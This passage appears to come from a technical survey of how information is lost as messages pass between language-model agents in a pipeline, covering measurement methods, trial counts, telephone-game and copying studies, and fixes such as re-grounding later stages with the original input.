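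Question-answering recall is the share of planted facts that a grader can recover by answering questions about the message. It allows for paraphrase, but the questions tell the grader what to look for. A grader asked whether a page reports a defect serious enough to halt a release will find one mentioned in passing near the bottom, but a manager who wasn't looking for it might miss it. The measure also doesn't detect false additions that no question covers. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* addresses this by checking every statement in a note against facts fixed before any agent wrote anything.

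Final accuracy, the share of correct decisions at the end, comes closest to what the designer cares about, but it doesn't show where a loss occurred, and an agent that never received the signal can still guess correctly. In a smaller version of Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent had to tell a second which entry it needed from a table of yes-or-no decisions. With the model Gemma, the first agent left out the request in 32 of 50 exchanges, yet the final answer was correct in 35. If the answer was right in all 18 exchanges that included the request and in half of the other 32 by chance, the total would be 34. An accuracy of 70% is therefore consistent with most requests never being sent.

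Low accuracy can also mislead. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) withdrew a headline result because it reflected a collapse in answer formatting. They warn that when the scoring program can read only 4.5% of the answers in a condition, the score measures formatting, not reasoning. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* recommends reporting the number of losses at each boundary alongside accuracy. It treats how often a boundary fails separately from whether the failure changes the answer.

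### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, Fernandez (2026) groups messages by their true label, averages the embeddings in each group and measures the distance between these averages. In one experiment, an evaluator received neutral reports of political claims and looked for reasons to believe them. The distance between the averages rose from 0.1415 for the original claims to 0.2052 for the evaluator's texts.

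The evaluator cannot have created information about which claims were true, because the data-processing inequality forbids it. But the inequality limits mutual information, not distance, and a relay can increase distance just by using more contrasting words. Suppose an embedding is a single number. The first model's flags are at 0.1 and its clean reports at 0, because they differ by only one phrase. Reports on defective releases average 0.09 and reports on sound ones 0.01, a distance of 0.08. A relay then turns flags into urgent warnings at 1 and clean reports into short all-clears at 0, but reverses one message in ten. The averages become 0.82 and 0.18, so the distance grows eightfold to 0.64, while the information about the release falls by 42%.

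An evaluator may also know from its training that a claim is false and say so. This makes the message easier to interpret, but a reader with the same knowledge could have recognised the error from the claim alone.

Distance can also shrink without loss, for instance when a relay puts every report into the same house style but keeps the one word that matters. Fernandez did not control separately for style, length or shared vocabulary. The language of the prompts also affected the results of a different experiment, where the 41.7% fall in distance reported in the paper's first version became 10.3% when Fernandez replaced Italian prompts with English ones to match the data. A sudden change in distance is a reason to read the messages, but it doesn't show whether a warning survived.

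### Estimating mutual information for summaries

He, Narayan and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate how much information a summary keeps about its source. They study a compressor, a model that turns a long document X into a summary Z, and a predictor, a second model that answers a question from the summary. Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of each summary across all possible documents. They instead take N documents, generate M summaries of each, and compute

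Î(X; Z) = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ [log p(zᵢⱼ | xᵢ) − log((1/N) Σₗ p(zᵢⱼ | xₗ))]

Here zᵢⱼ is the j-th summary of document i. The first term is the log-probability of the summary given its own document, and the second is the log of its average probability over all N documents. In the experiments, the probabilities also depend on the question.

On the two main datasets, N and M are both 20. A summary that fits all 20 documents equally well contributes zero. One that fits two of them equally well and no others contributes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). One that fits only its own document contributes ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, which is the maximum. Because of this ceiling, the estimator must underestimate the true information whenever it exceeds 3.0 nats, although He and colleagues call the estimator unbiased.

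Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave nonsense a high probability, so a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters from another family usually calculated the probabilities instead. Changing this proxy model shifted the estimates by a constant amount but did not change how they rose with compressor size. When an estimate was slightly negative, He and colleagues set it to zero.

The choice of compressor mattered more than the choice of predictor. On questions about long clinical records, replacing a Qwen-2.5 compressor of 1.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%. The larger compressor's summaries were 4.6 times shorter and carried 5.4 times as much estimated information per token. Because they were shorter, producing them took only 1.3% more computation. Enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12% on the clinical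 questions and 1% on questions about financial reports. Asking for three, six or nine sentences changed the length of the summaries but had little effect on accuracy or estimated information.

On web pages, more estimated information correlated with lower perplexity, meaning that a model gave the correct answer a higher probability (r = −0.84, R² = 0.71). In a simplified research pipeline, compressors with as few as 3 billion parameters reached 99% of a frontier model's score at 26% of the API cost. Most of the compressors were older models that do not reason before answering, and most tests involved a single summary, so the exact ratios may not hold for current systems.

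The estimator's main weakness for a designed signal is that it measures how well a summary identifies its document, rather than whether it keeps a particular detail. In one of the study's examples, the question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The summary gave her name, date of birth and treatments but reduced much of the list of affected organs to "multiple metastases", leaving out the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone. Such a summary would probably score near the maximum, since it could hardly describe any other patient. A single information score also does not distinguish between the kinds of error that He and colleagues found in the compressors' faulty summaries, of which 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer and 30.4% omitted necessary details.

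The method is useful for choosing a general-purpose summariser. A designer testing a flag can skip it, because the table of true and recovered states gives the error rates. The designer can then calculate the mutual information about the release directly from those rates and the share of defective releases.

### Controls

When two runs of a pipeline end differently, the cause may be the change under test or random variation in the relays' wording. A paired fork helps separate the two. Zeng took messages after the third hop, replaced one person's name with another, and sent both versions through the last three relays. Everything before the fork was identical, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from the changed name. In the release pipeline, the designer could delete the flag from one copy of the subagent's report and compare the final pages. Forking some messages into two unchanged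 copies would show how much the pages vary by chance. A fork only works on messages that still contain the content to be changed. In Zeng's test, only 164 of 200 chains still contained the name at the fork, so the results describe only those chains.

Another problem arises when the designer tests a repair by adding text. Suppose the reviewing model also receives the first model's original message, and more flags then reach the manager. The cause could be the message's content or the longer prompt. Bu and colleagues tested this with maths problems. Showing later stages the original problem again raised one model's accuracy by 27.5 points. A placebo that kept the problem's layout and word count but replaced every word, or every word but one, with blanks changed the accuracy of three models by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points. The placebo added between 60% and 109% as many tokens as the real text,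 however, so a designer should match placebo length in tokens rather than words.

The versions being compared should also have the same token budget. When Chu and Shen allowed 64 tokens for messages, sending as much of a table as would fit, one labelled entry at a time, led to 74 correct answers out of 100, while asking for the relevant entry first led to 100. But with a more compact encoding, the whole table fitted into 64 tokens, and sending it was as good as asking first in all 50 cases they sampled. So even with equal budgets, one method can do better only because the other uses a wasteful format.

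Reasoning tokens need to be counted separately, because matching only the visible messages would hide differences in reasoning between formats. Zeng's strong relay used an average of 574 hidden reasoning tokens per hop to write JSON, a structured data format, and 139 to write prose under an instruction to keep every detail.

### How many trials are enough

If a relay drops each flag independently with probability p, it passes on all n flags with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test shows no losses, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the largest value that would still produce a loss-free test at least 5% of the time. For 100 flags, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of flags gives nearly the same answer.

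Five relays that each lose 3% of flags would together lose 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A designer who has tested only one relay, found that it loses at most 3%, and assumes that the other four are no worse therefore cannot rule out a 14% loss across the pipeline. Lowering that limit to 5% requires showing that the tested relay loses at most about 1%, which takes about 300 loss-free trials. It is simpler to send about 60 flags through the whole pipeline. If all of them arrive, this shows that the pipeline loses at most 5%.

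| Loss-free test of a five-relay pipeline | Calls to relays | Upper limit end to end | What the designer assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 full runs | 300 | 5% | Nothing about how losses combine |
| 60 separate trials of each relay | 300 | 5% | Relays lose flags independently |
| 100 trials of one relay | 100 | 14% | Relays lose flags independently, and the other four are no worse |
| 300 trials of one relay | 300 | 5% | Relays lose flags independently, and the other four are no worse |

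If each relay loses flags independently of the others, testing each relay 60 times gives the same limit as 60 full runs, because the chance of seeing no losses is the same in both tests.

The disadvantage of testing relays separately is that the designer has to assume how the losses combine. Singh and Pawar placed a check after each of the first three stages of their pipeline, and the checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted errors. If the misses were independent, 10.6% of the errors would have survived, but 16.2% did. The first check alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught only 76.9%, so errors that got past the first usually got past the others. Running the whole pipeline includes this dependence in the measurement automatically.

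The 60 runs must all start with a flag. The first model flags only 90% of defective releases, so the designer would need to plant about 67 defects to get 60 flags. Another 60 runs that start with clean reports would test whether the pipeline adds flags. Even if all 120 messages arrive correctly, the pipeline might drop 5% of flags and add a flag to 5% of clean reports. In that worst case, a flag on the final page would mean a 41% risk of a defect, still above the manager's 30% threshold.

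Even a good pipeline that loses only 1% of flags has a 45% chance of failing this test by losing at least one flag in 60 runs. A test that allows one loss requires 93 runs, and the designer has to choose it before seeing any results. Detecting a small difference between two versions takes even more trials. With 200 problems answered under both conditions, Bu and colleagues could typically measure a difference only to within about 5.5 percentage points.

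These calculations assume independent trials that resemble real use. If all sixty runs use the same release, or only obvious defects, the results are weak evidence about other releases or borderline defects.

If flags go missing in the full runs, the designer can use the saved messages to find where each one was lost, then test the suspected relay separately. Finding a serious fault takes few trials. For example, a relay that drops 20% of flags has a better than 95% chance of dropping at least one flag in 14 trials.

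## Judging relays that are told to repeat a message

People often expect a message to change as it passes along a chain of language models, as it does in the children's game of telephone. The data-processing inequality allows this but doesn't require it, so only experiments can show how well real models repeat a message when that is their only task. The early experiments found heavy damage, but they mostly gave the relays other tasks.

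### Retelling and translating

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues sent 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 relays. Each chain used one of six models, the newest being GPT-4o-mini, and one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran five chains for every combination of text, model and instruction. At each hop, programs scored the text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

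Whatever their starting point, the texts tended to move towards a preferred value, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. To locate it, they fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

final score = a + s × initial score

If s lies between 0 and 1, running the chain repeatedly moves every text's score toward a/(1 − s), and the strength of the attraction is 1 − s. Suppose the urgency of a report, scored from 0 to 1, followed such a line with a = 0.3 and s = 0.25. After the first 50 hops, the most urgent report would score 0.55 and the least urgent 0.3. After another 50, they would score 0.44 and 0.38, and a reader who judged severity by tone could hardly tell them apart.

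Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero. Attraction was weakest when the relays had to rephrase the text and strongest when they had to continue it, so a tighter instruction kept more of the original. The models also drifted in different directions, with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shortening texts on average and GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthening them. But none of the four scores measures whether a fact survived, and a warning can become longer and more polite while still containing its flag.

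In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) checked whether facts survived repeated translation. Their relays translated short English documents into another language and back for 100 rounds. A judge model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then compared the factual claims in each English version with the original. On news articles, the average gradient of this factual score for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.004 per round with French and −0.018 with Thai. For Mistral-7B, the figures were −0.007 and −0.038. These averages can be used to rank the languages but not to predict a final score, since 100 rounds at −0.018 would take the score below zero. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with the two models taking turns at random, the score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds.

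In one Thai chain, the number 50,000 was still there after a hundred rounds, but its currency and nearly everything it referred to had changed. In the original article, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it.

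Even in these experiments, the damage depended on more than the length of the chain. When Mohamed and colleagues set Llama's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) almost to zero in the French chains, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. A more restrictive prompt also preserved more facts. But a low temperature doesn't always help, since *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that always choosing the most probable word made models distort expressions of certainty 9% to 20% more.

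These results come from models that are now old, and the ones Mohamed and colleagues used were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Translation also forces every relay to replace every word, so translation results are weak evidence about a relay that may leave the words unchanged.

### Five formats and two relays

Zeng's relays only had to repeat a message over six hops. Each one received only the previous message and had to reissue the complete handoff in a set format. Each brief contained twelve invented facts and described a software migration, an incident or a shipment. In the main comparison, a strong relay passed on 100 briefs in each of five formats, and a weak one, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, passed on 50. Zeng measured question-answering recall.

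| Format | What the relay has to write | Strong relay: recall after six hops | Strong relay: hidden reasoning tokens per hop | Weak relay: points lost between hops 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Prose of any kind | 99.8% | 86 | 21.8 |
| Precise prose | Prose that conveys every fact and keeps names, numbers and codes verbatim | 100% | 139 | 14.5 |
| JSON | Entries under six fixed keys, such as people, quantities and prohibitions | 99.7% | 574 | 4.7 |
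| Triples | Lines of subject, predicate and object | 98.5% | 355 | 20.7 |
| Key-value | A flat list of labels and values, with no fixed set of labels | 97.7% | 329 | 14.2 |

The recall figures for the strong relay cover the 50 briefs that both relays carried. Over all 100 briefs, its recall was at least 97.3% in every format. Nearly all of the small loss occurred when the first relay converted the brief into the required format, except in free prose, which lost only 0.4 points over the six hops. In practice, relays can therefore avoid the steady decay from hop to hop that the geometric formulas predict for a fixed error rate.

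The 97.3% figure is an average over twelve facts, so it doesn't give the chance that a flag arrives. It means about one fact is lost for every three briefs. If all those losses fell on the same kind of fact, that fact would be missing from 32% of the final messages. The perfect result for precise prose is also uncertain, since 100 chains without a loss can't rule out losses in about 3% of chains.

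Real relays usually have other work to do besides repeating a message. In a further test with 60 briefs, Zeng had the strong relay first explain which item was the most time-critical, and a program removed this analysis before passing the message on. Token use rose by between 24% and 53%, depending on the format. Recall after six hops changed by less than half a point in every format, and the confidence intervals rule out a change of more than 1.8 points. Zeng did not try this with the weak relay, where extra work seems more likely to do harm.

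### Converting a message and keeping it stable

With the weak relay, recall after six hops ranged from 81.7% for precise prose to 61.2% for triples. If flags were lost at the same rate as the average fact, the first model's 90 flags per 100 defective releases would fall to about 74 in the best format and 55 in the worst.

Formats affected the weak relay in two ways. At the first hop, the relay had to convert a prose brief into the required format, and it did this poorly when the format was rigid. It kept 96.2% of the facts in precise prose but only 80.0% in JSON and 76.5% in key-value lists. From the second hop on, each message was already in the right format, and the results depended on how much the relay altered it in rewriting. The relay altered JSON far less than any other format, so JSON rose from fourth place after the first hop to second after the sixth.

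Zeng gives two reasons to doubt that JSON looked stable only because the conversion had already destroyed the most fragile facts. Key-value lists lost about as much in the conversion but then drifted three times as far as JSON. Also, 94% of the facts that JSON carried correctly after the first hop were still correct after the sixth, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats. Zeng attributes JSON's stability to its fixed set of keys, which gives each fact a permanent place, whereas a relay can rename the labels in a key-value list at each hop. That is plausible, but Zeng tested only one format with fixed keys, so JSON's nested layout or the model's familiarity with JSON from training could also explain the result.

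JSON did not overtake precise prose within the six hops. It started 16.2 points behind and gained about 2 points per hop, so it would catch up at the ninth or tenth hop if the trend continues. Nobody has run the chains that far. For the three hops of the release pipeline, the same linear trends give a weak relay about 90% recall with precise prose and 78% with JSON. JSON might make sense for weak relays in a chain several times as long. Zeng also suggests having a strong model convert the message to JSON once and weak relays pass it on. Zeng predicts that this would avoid the loss at the first hop but has not tested it.

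With the strong relay, the choice between precise prose and JSON is mostly about token use. Precise prose took 143 tokens per message and JSON took 194, a saving of 26%. Including hidden reasoning, the totals were 282 and 768, so one sentence asking the relay to keep every detail saved 63% of the tokens with no loss in recall. A designer may still want JSON because software can read it and check that the flag field is present.

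### Errors survive too

A relay that changes nothing will also leave mistakes unchanged. Zeng tested this with the paired fork by putting a wrong name in one copy of each message from the weak relay. Three hops later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the unaltered copies, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%. Precise prose kept the wrong name every time. Key-value lists lost it most often, but they also lost the correct name most often.

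The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. The estimates are imprecise for some formats, though, and in free prose the data are still consistent with a loss of up to 13 points. The test was also easy in this respect, because nothing else in a brief depended on the name. A wrong deadline, for example, could lead a relay to "correct" the dates around it.

For the same reason, no relay could have repaired the error. The correct name appeared nowhere else in the message, so a relay could not tell that anything was wrong. Errors that conflict with other parts of a message might be easier to catch, but Zeng did not test those. In the release pipeline, perfect relays would likewise pass on all of the first model's false alarms.

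### How much depends on the instruction

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) concludes that the high fidelity reported earlier in retelling chains was an artefact of prompting. The paper audits simulations that use language models in place of human groups, and it repeats five of them with changed instructions. One is a telephone game with 15 agents, whose original prompt told them to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the messages moved away from the original significantly faster, as measured by embedding similarity.

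This is a fair criticism of simulations of human gossip, since nobody tells people to repeat a rumour accurately. But a designer can give that instruction, and the experiment suggests that it works. This result agrees with the weaker attraction that Perez and colleagues found for rephrasing and with the effect of restrictive prompts in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains.

The paper also reports no significant difference between agents without the accuracy instruction and agents told to be "as inaccurate as possible". That comparison is too imprecise to show that the two groups behave alike. Its estimated effect is four times as large as the effect of removing the accuracy instruction, and its standard error is nearly ten times as large. Embedding similarity is also a poor measure of whether a particular fact survived.

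Zeng's results don't show how strong relays behave without such an instruction, because even the free-prose relays had to reissue the complete handoff. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) come closer to testing this in *Lost Before Translation*, where they had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on a 195-word news article and told each relay to share "the important parts". On average, 8.8 of the 26 marked details remained after 100 hops. Most of the loss came in the first 20 hops, after which the text settled at about nine details. The two experiments also differ in model, text and number of hops, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. Running Zeng's briefs with Ghafouri and Ferrara's prompt would isolate it.

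A designer who tells a relay to "share the important parts" is asking it to choose what to pass on, so a relay that drops a flag it considers minor has followed its instructions. The same is true in pipelines where each stage analyses or edits the content.

### Newer models and exact copying

Zeng is the study's only author, and the briefs were synthetic, in English and all of the same density. The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash, a detail given only in an appendix. Zeng began repeating the experiment with a second model, mimo-v2.5-pro, but the budget ran out after 66 to 76 complete chains per format. In those chains, precise prose and JSON kept at least 99.5% of the facts after six hops, free prose kept 95.1% and key-value lists kept 90.7%, as measured by verbatim matching. The pattern is the same, although verbatim matching counts harmless rewording as loss. No other team appears to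 have repeated the study, and nobody seems to have run it on the strongest models of 2026.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* does include a recent model, gpt-6.1-sol. When each new agent in its chains received the complete record of all earlier attempts, the chain did as well as one agent that had kept its own history, so changing agents did not in itself hurt performance. But software, not a model, passed on the record, so this result is little evidence of how well models copy. The study also found that requiring agents to keep a structured ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open barely improved their notes about rules they had not yet worked out.

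Recent work on exact copying is less reassuring. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial fraction of inputs that fitted easily into their context windows, and accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%.

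The likely cause is the way these models copy. Wen and colleagues argue that a model finds an earlier place where the last few symbols occurred and writes whatever came next there. Ordinary prose usually has only one such place, but repetitive text has many, so the model can continue from the wrong one. To test this, they built 1,000-symbol strings by repeating a short block and changing some symbols at random. The more repetition remained intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports the same contrast between random and repetitive strings. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped too early and sometimes returned nothing.

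Models can also fail to copy ordinary documents exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced contract passages exactly in 56% of cases. This standard is much stricter than Zeng's, because one changed comma counts as a failure, but a contract clause or a line of code may have to meet it.

These failures threaten the evidence attached to the flag, such as a test log, a table of timings or a list of affected record numbers. Software should copy such material, and the relay should only refer to it. The flag itself is probably safe, because a short warning in plain words contains little repetition.

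### Checking a relay before relying on it

The designer should first check that the relay's prompt includes instructions to convey every item and to keep names, numbers and severity labels verbatim. If the prompt also includes an instruction to be brief, the relay has to condense as well as repeat, and Zeng's figures for the strong relay no longer apply.

The test then has to use the models that will do the work, including any cheaper model the system switches to when busy. With the same briefs and instructions, Zeng's strong and weak relays differed by 18 points in precise prose and 37 in triples. One weak relay among several strong ones could account for most of a pipeline's loss.

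The test chain also needs to be as long as the real one, because a good result after one or two hops may not last. In Perez and colleagues' chains, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B when taking inspiration from a source, but after nine hops Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, 2026) found something similar for models that repeatedly edit documents. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after twenty.

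Finally, the designer should include messages without a flag. Each of Zeng's briefs contained all twelve facts, so recall could detect missing facts but not invented ones. Because most releases are sound, even a low rate of invented flags would weaken the warning.

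## Finding the stage that discards information and repairing it

Many pipeline stages do something harder than repeat a message. A stage that only repeats can do well without knowing what the message is for, because its job is to keep everything. A stage that selects what to pass on has to guess what later stages will need, often without seeing their instructions. A stage that solves a problem passes on its conclusion and drops most of the evidence, so later stages can't check the conclusion or use the evidence for anything else. A stronger model may not help, since it may follow a harmful instruction more closely.

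Suppose the first model in the release pipeline finds that a database migration deletes a backup and wipes the server holding the only other copy. A summariser told to list the affected components writes "one migration, one backup, one server". The list is correct, but the summariser could write the same list for a harmless migration, so the manager can't tell from it that this one destroys data.

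### A chain whose first agent may not answer

Ao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Working alone, the model got 90.7% right. They then built chains in which only the first agent saw the question. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Another model, o4-mini, fell from 89.9% alone to 37.0% in a chain of three.

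The prompts in the paper's appendix explain much of this. The first agent had to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. It had no instruction to copy out the four options, so even an excellent analysis could omit one or more of them. In the three-agent chain, the second agent had to reason through the options using only this analysis, and the third had to choose a letter.

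The results also suggest that the first instruction caused most of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy fell by more than half at the first handoff, and adding a third agent did not lower it further. The drop with five agents suggests that extra rewriting also lowers accuracy somewhat.

In another three-agent chain, the agents passed on a probability for each of the four options, and the last agent chose the option with the highest. This chain got 75.2% right, but on only 50 questions. The prose chain got 58.1% right on 50 questions, so the comparable gain is 17 points, not the 32 suggested by comparing with 43.5%. The first agent also had to estimate the answer, which the prose prompt had forbidden, so the experiment doesn't show that numbers survive better than words. It does suggest that a message has to contain either a judgement or enough material for a later stage to make one.

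Ao and colleagues also compared the final agent's probabilities with those of the single agent. In the three-agent chain, accuracy dropped most on the questions where the two sets of probabilities differed most (r = 0.72). This is consistent with their theorem about distorted posteriors, but also with almost any other explanation of why the chain failed.

### The cost of hiding the original problem

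In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu and colleagues isolate the effect of what each stage can see. The first stage of their main pipeline lists the quantities in a maths problem and what the problem asks for. Three more stages work towards the answer. In the strict version, each later stage sees only the previous stage's output. In the re-grounded version, it also sees the original problem. Both versions use the same model, stage prompts and limit on output length, and

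decomposition tax = re-grounded accuracy − strict accuracy

The tests covered 21 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each test used 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, which has school word problems with awkward numbers, or MATH-500, which has competition mathematics. The largest difference between the strict and re-grounded pipelines was 40.5 points, for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500. The strict pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems, the re-grounded one 55.5%, and a single call to the same model 79.5%. Re-grounding therefore closed about 63% of the gap between the strict pipeline and the single call, but splitting up the work still lowered accuracy by 24 points.

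Of the 20 models that ran the four-stage pipeline, 17 showed a loss of accuracy on MATH-500 with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. The re-grounded version of this pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. A designer whose task fits into one call may therefore be better off not splitting it.

The re-grounded stages read longer prompts, but the placebo described earlier, which replaced the problem's words with blanks, recovered nothing. Bu and colleagues ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, though, and the largest taxes came from MATH-500. They also did not test whether the strict pipeline would catch up if given the same number of extra tokens for reasoning.

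With half of the problem's words visible, three models recovered almost nothing. With three quarters visible, they recovered 40%, 31% and 15% of what they recovered with the full problem. This makes sense, because a word problem that lacks one necessary number is as unsolvable as one that lacks several. A designer who re-grounds a stage with an excerpt therefore has to be sure that the excerpt contains everything the stage needs.

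### One clause in one prompt

Much of the tax depended on how one stage was told to write its message. In a three-stage pipeline, Bu and colleagues asked this stage either for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" or for those and "every relationship stated between them". They also had it write either a list or prose. The table shows the tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500.

| What the stage has to keep | Prose | List |
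|---|---|---|
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 points | 36.5 points |
| Quantities, the question and relationships | 4.5 points | 7.0 points |

Adding the clause about relationships cut the tax on the list from 36.5 to 7.0 points. Switching from a list to prose, without adding the clause, cut it to 11.5. A sentence such as "Tom has twice as many as Ana had before the sale" is hard to break into a list of quantities, but prose tends to keep it whole.

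Gemma 3 12B is an extreme case. The clause lowered the tax on lists for all nine models tested on MATH-500, but the average reduction was about 12 points. On GSM-Hard it helped three of four models and made no difference to the fourth. A lower tax doesn't always mean a better pipeline, because the tax also falls if the re-grounded version gets worse while the strict version stays the same. A designer who tries such a clause should check accuracy in the pipeline they will run.

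In the release pipeline, a similar clause could require the summariser to keep the conditions under which each defect occurs and what it would affect. That would have preserved the warning about the backup. But the designer has to know beforehand which kinds of detail matter, because the clause may not preserve other kinds.

### Showing the original after the loss

If only one stage can see the original problem again, the stage that solves it can be a better choice than an earlier one, even though later stages depend on the earlier one's output. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which one stage restates the problem in full, the next condenses the restatement and a later stage solves the problem. With Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing the problem to every later stage raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Showing it only to the solving stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, whereas showing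 it only to the condensing stage lowered accuracy by 2.5.

The condensing stage already had a full restatement, so the original gave it little new information, and its instructions still required it to discard the same things. The solving stage, however, was working from an incomplete message. The repair rule is therefore to show the original to the stage after the lossy interface.

This held for all seven models tested, on both sets of problems. It is less certain whether the wrong repair does harm. On MATH-500, re-grounding the condensing stage lowered accuracy for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7.0 points. Most of these drops are too small to be convincing individually, although seven in the same direction would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.016). On GSM-Hard, the same repair lowered accuracy for only three of the seven models.

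The rule doesn't always identify a single best stage. When Bu and colleagues moved the lossy interface to the start of the pipeline, two stages came after it, and re-grounding either one helped about equally. They had predicted that re-grounding the earlier one would help more.

In the invented test results for the release pipeline, the subagent passed on 97 of 99 flags and the summariser then lost about a fifth of them. The rule is to show the first model's message to the reviewing model or print it on the manager's page. Showing it to the summariser would probably do little, because the summariser already received nearly all the flags.

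A later stage could also look up the original only when it needs to, which changes what the report should contain. Ao and colleagues give the example of a service centre that can handle 11 of 12 appointments itself and needs one outside provider for the other. A specialist with room for only one yes-or-no answer could report whether a particular provider is available, which may settle the plan immediately, or whether any provider is. A "yes" to the second question doesn't identify the provider, but the coordinator then knows that opening the record will be enough to find one. Similarly, a very short page for the release manager might be most useful if it flags that a serious finding exists and gives its location.

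### Correcting errors from earlier stages

A stage that sees the original may also be able to correct a mistake it receives. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* by adding a false calculation step and a wrong answer to the first stage's output. They ran 120 GSM-Hard problems through a four-stage pipeline and varied how many of the later stages could see the problem. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

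| Later stages that see the problem | Accuracy without the planted error | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 20.8% |
| One | 70.0% | 53.3% |
| Two | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Three | 86.7% | 60.0% |

Re-grounding the stage that received the faulty message produced most of the recovery and added only about 60 tokens per problem. Re-grounding a second stage raised accuracy both with the error and without it, by 17 points in the latter case, so a designer who cares about correct decisions should try a second re-grounded stage before settling for one. The paper concludes that later re-grounded stages "buy nothing", which is true of its main measure, accuracy with the error divided by accuracy without it. That ratio rose from 37% to 76% with the first re-grounded stage and fell to 69% with the second.

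The study also tested an inspector, an agent that reviews another agent's work, with and without access to the original problem. On the four models tested, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with access. On the two Qwen models, the inspector without access did not change the result on any problem. This comparison was exploratory, but its result is what one would expect from the data-processing inequality.

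A stage with access to the original problem may still rely on a faulty message. When all three later stages had access to the problem, replacing the faulty message with an uninformative line raised accuracy by a further 20.8 points on Phi-4 and 12.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B, but had no clear effect on the Qwen models. Passing on the full history of earlier messages does not replace the original problem, because the history also contains the error.

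The prompts for re-grounded stages may have made matters worse. They included the original problem but still contained a statement that the stage did not have it. A designer should remove such contradictions and specify which text takes priority when the message and the original conflict. Bu and colleagues did not test whether these changes help.

### Why each stage needs its own test

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu and colleagues proposed a rule for finding the stage that needs repair by reading the prompts. Under this rule, a stage that receives a condensed message should lose accuracy if its instructions only let it write down the expressions to calculate. If it may reason step by step, it should be able to work out what it needs and lose no accuracy.

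The researchers recorded their predictions before running two new pipelines. One contained two identical condensing interfaces, followed by stages with different instructions. The table shows how many points of accuracy each stage recovered when it alone received the original problem.

| Model | Stage that may only write expressions | Stage that may reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
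| Gemma 3 12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The rule predicted no recovery in the right-hand column, but for every model the stage that could reason recovered more. In the other pipeline, every message was supposed to be sufficient, so the rule predicted no tax, but the measured taxes were −8.5, 6.0, 9.5 and 10.5 points. On two models, showing the problem to the stage that only formatted the answer recovered 14 points, although the rule implied that this could not help. Three of the rule's four decisive predictions failed, and the test of the fourth was void.

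One possible explanation is that the stage doing the main reasoning needs the original most, whatever its instructions allow. The experiment can't confirm this, because that stage was also the one allowed to reason step by step. The designer therefore has to test the stages separately. For the release pipeline, this means running the same planted cases through four versions: one unchanged, one that shows the first model's message to the summariser, one that shows it to the reviewing model, and one that shows it to both. The gains from single repairs may not add up, because two stages may recover the same missing fact.

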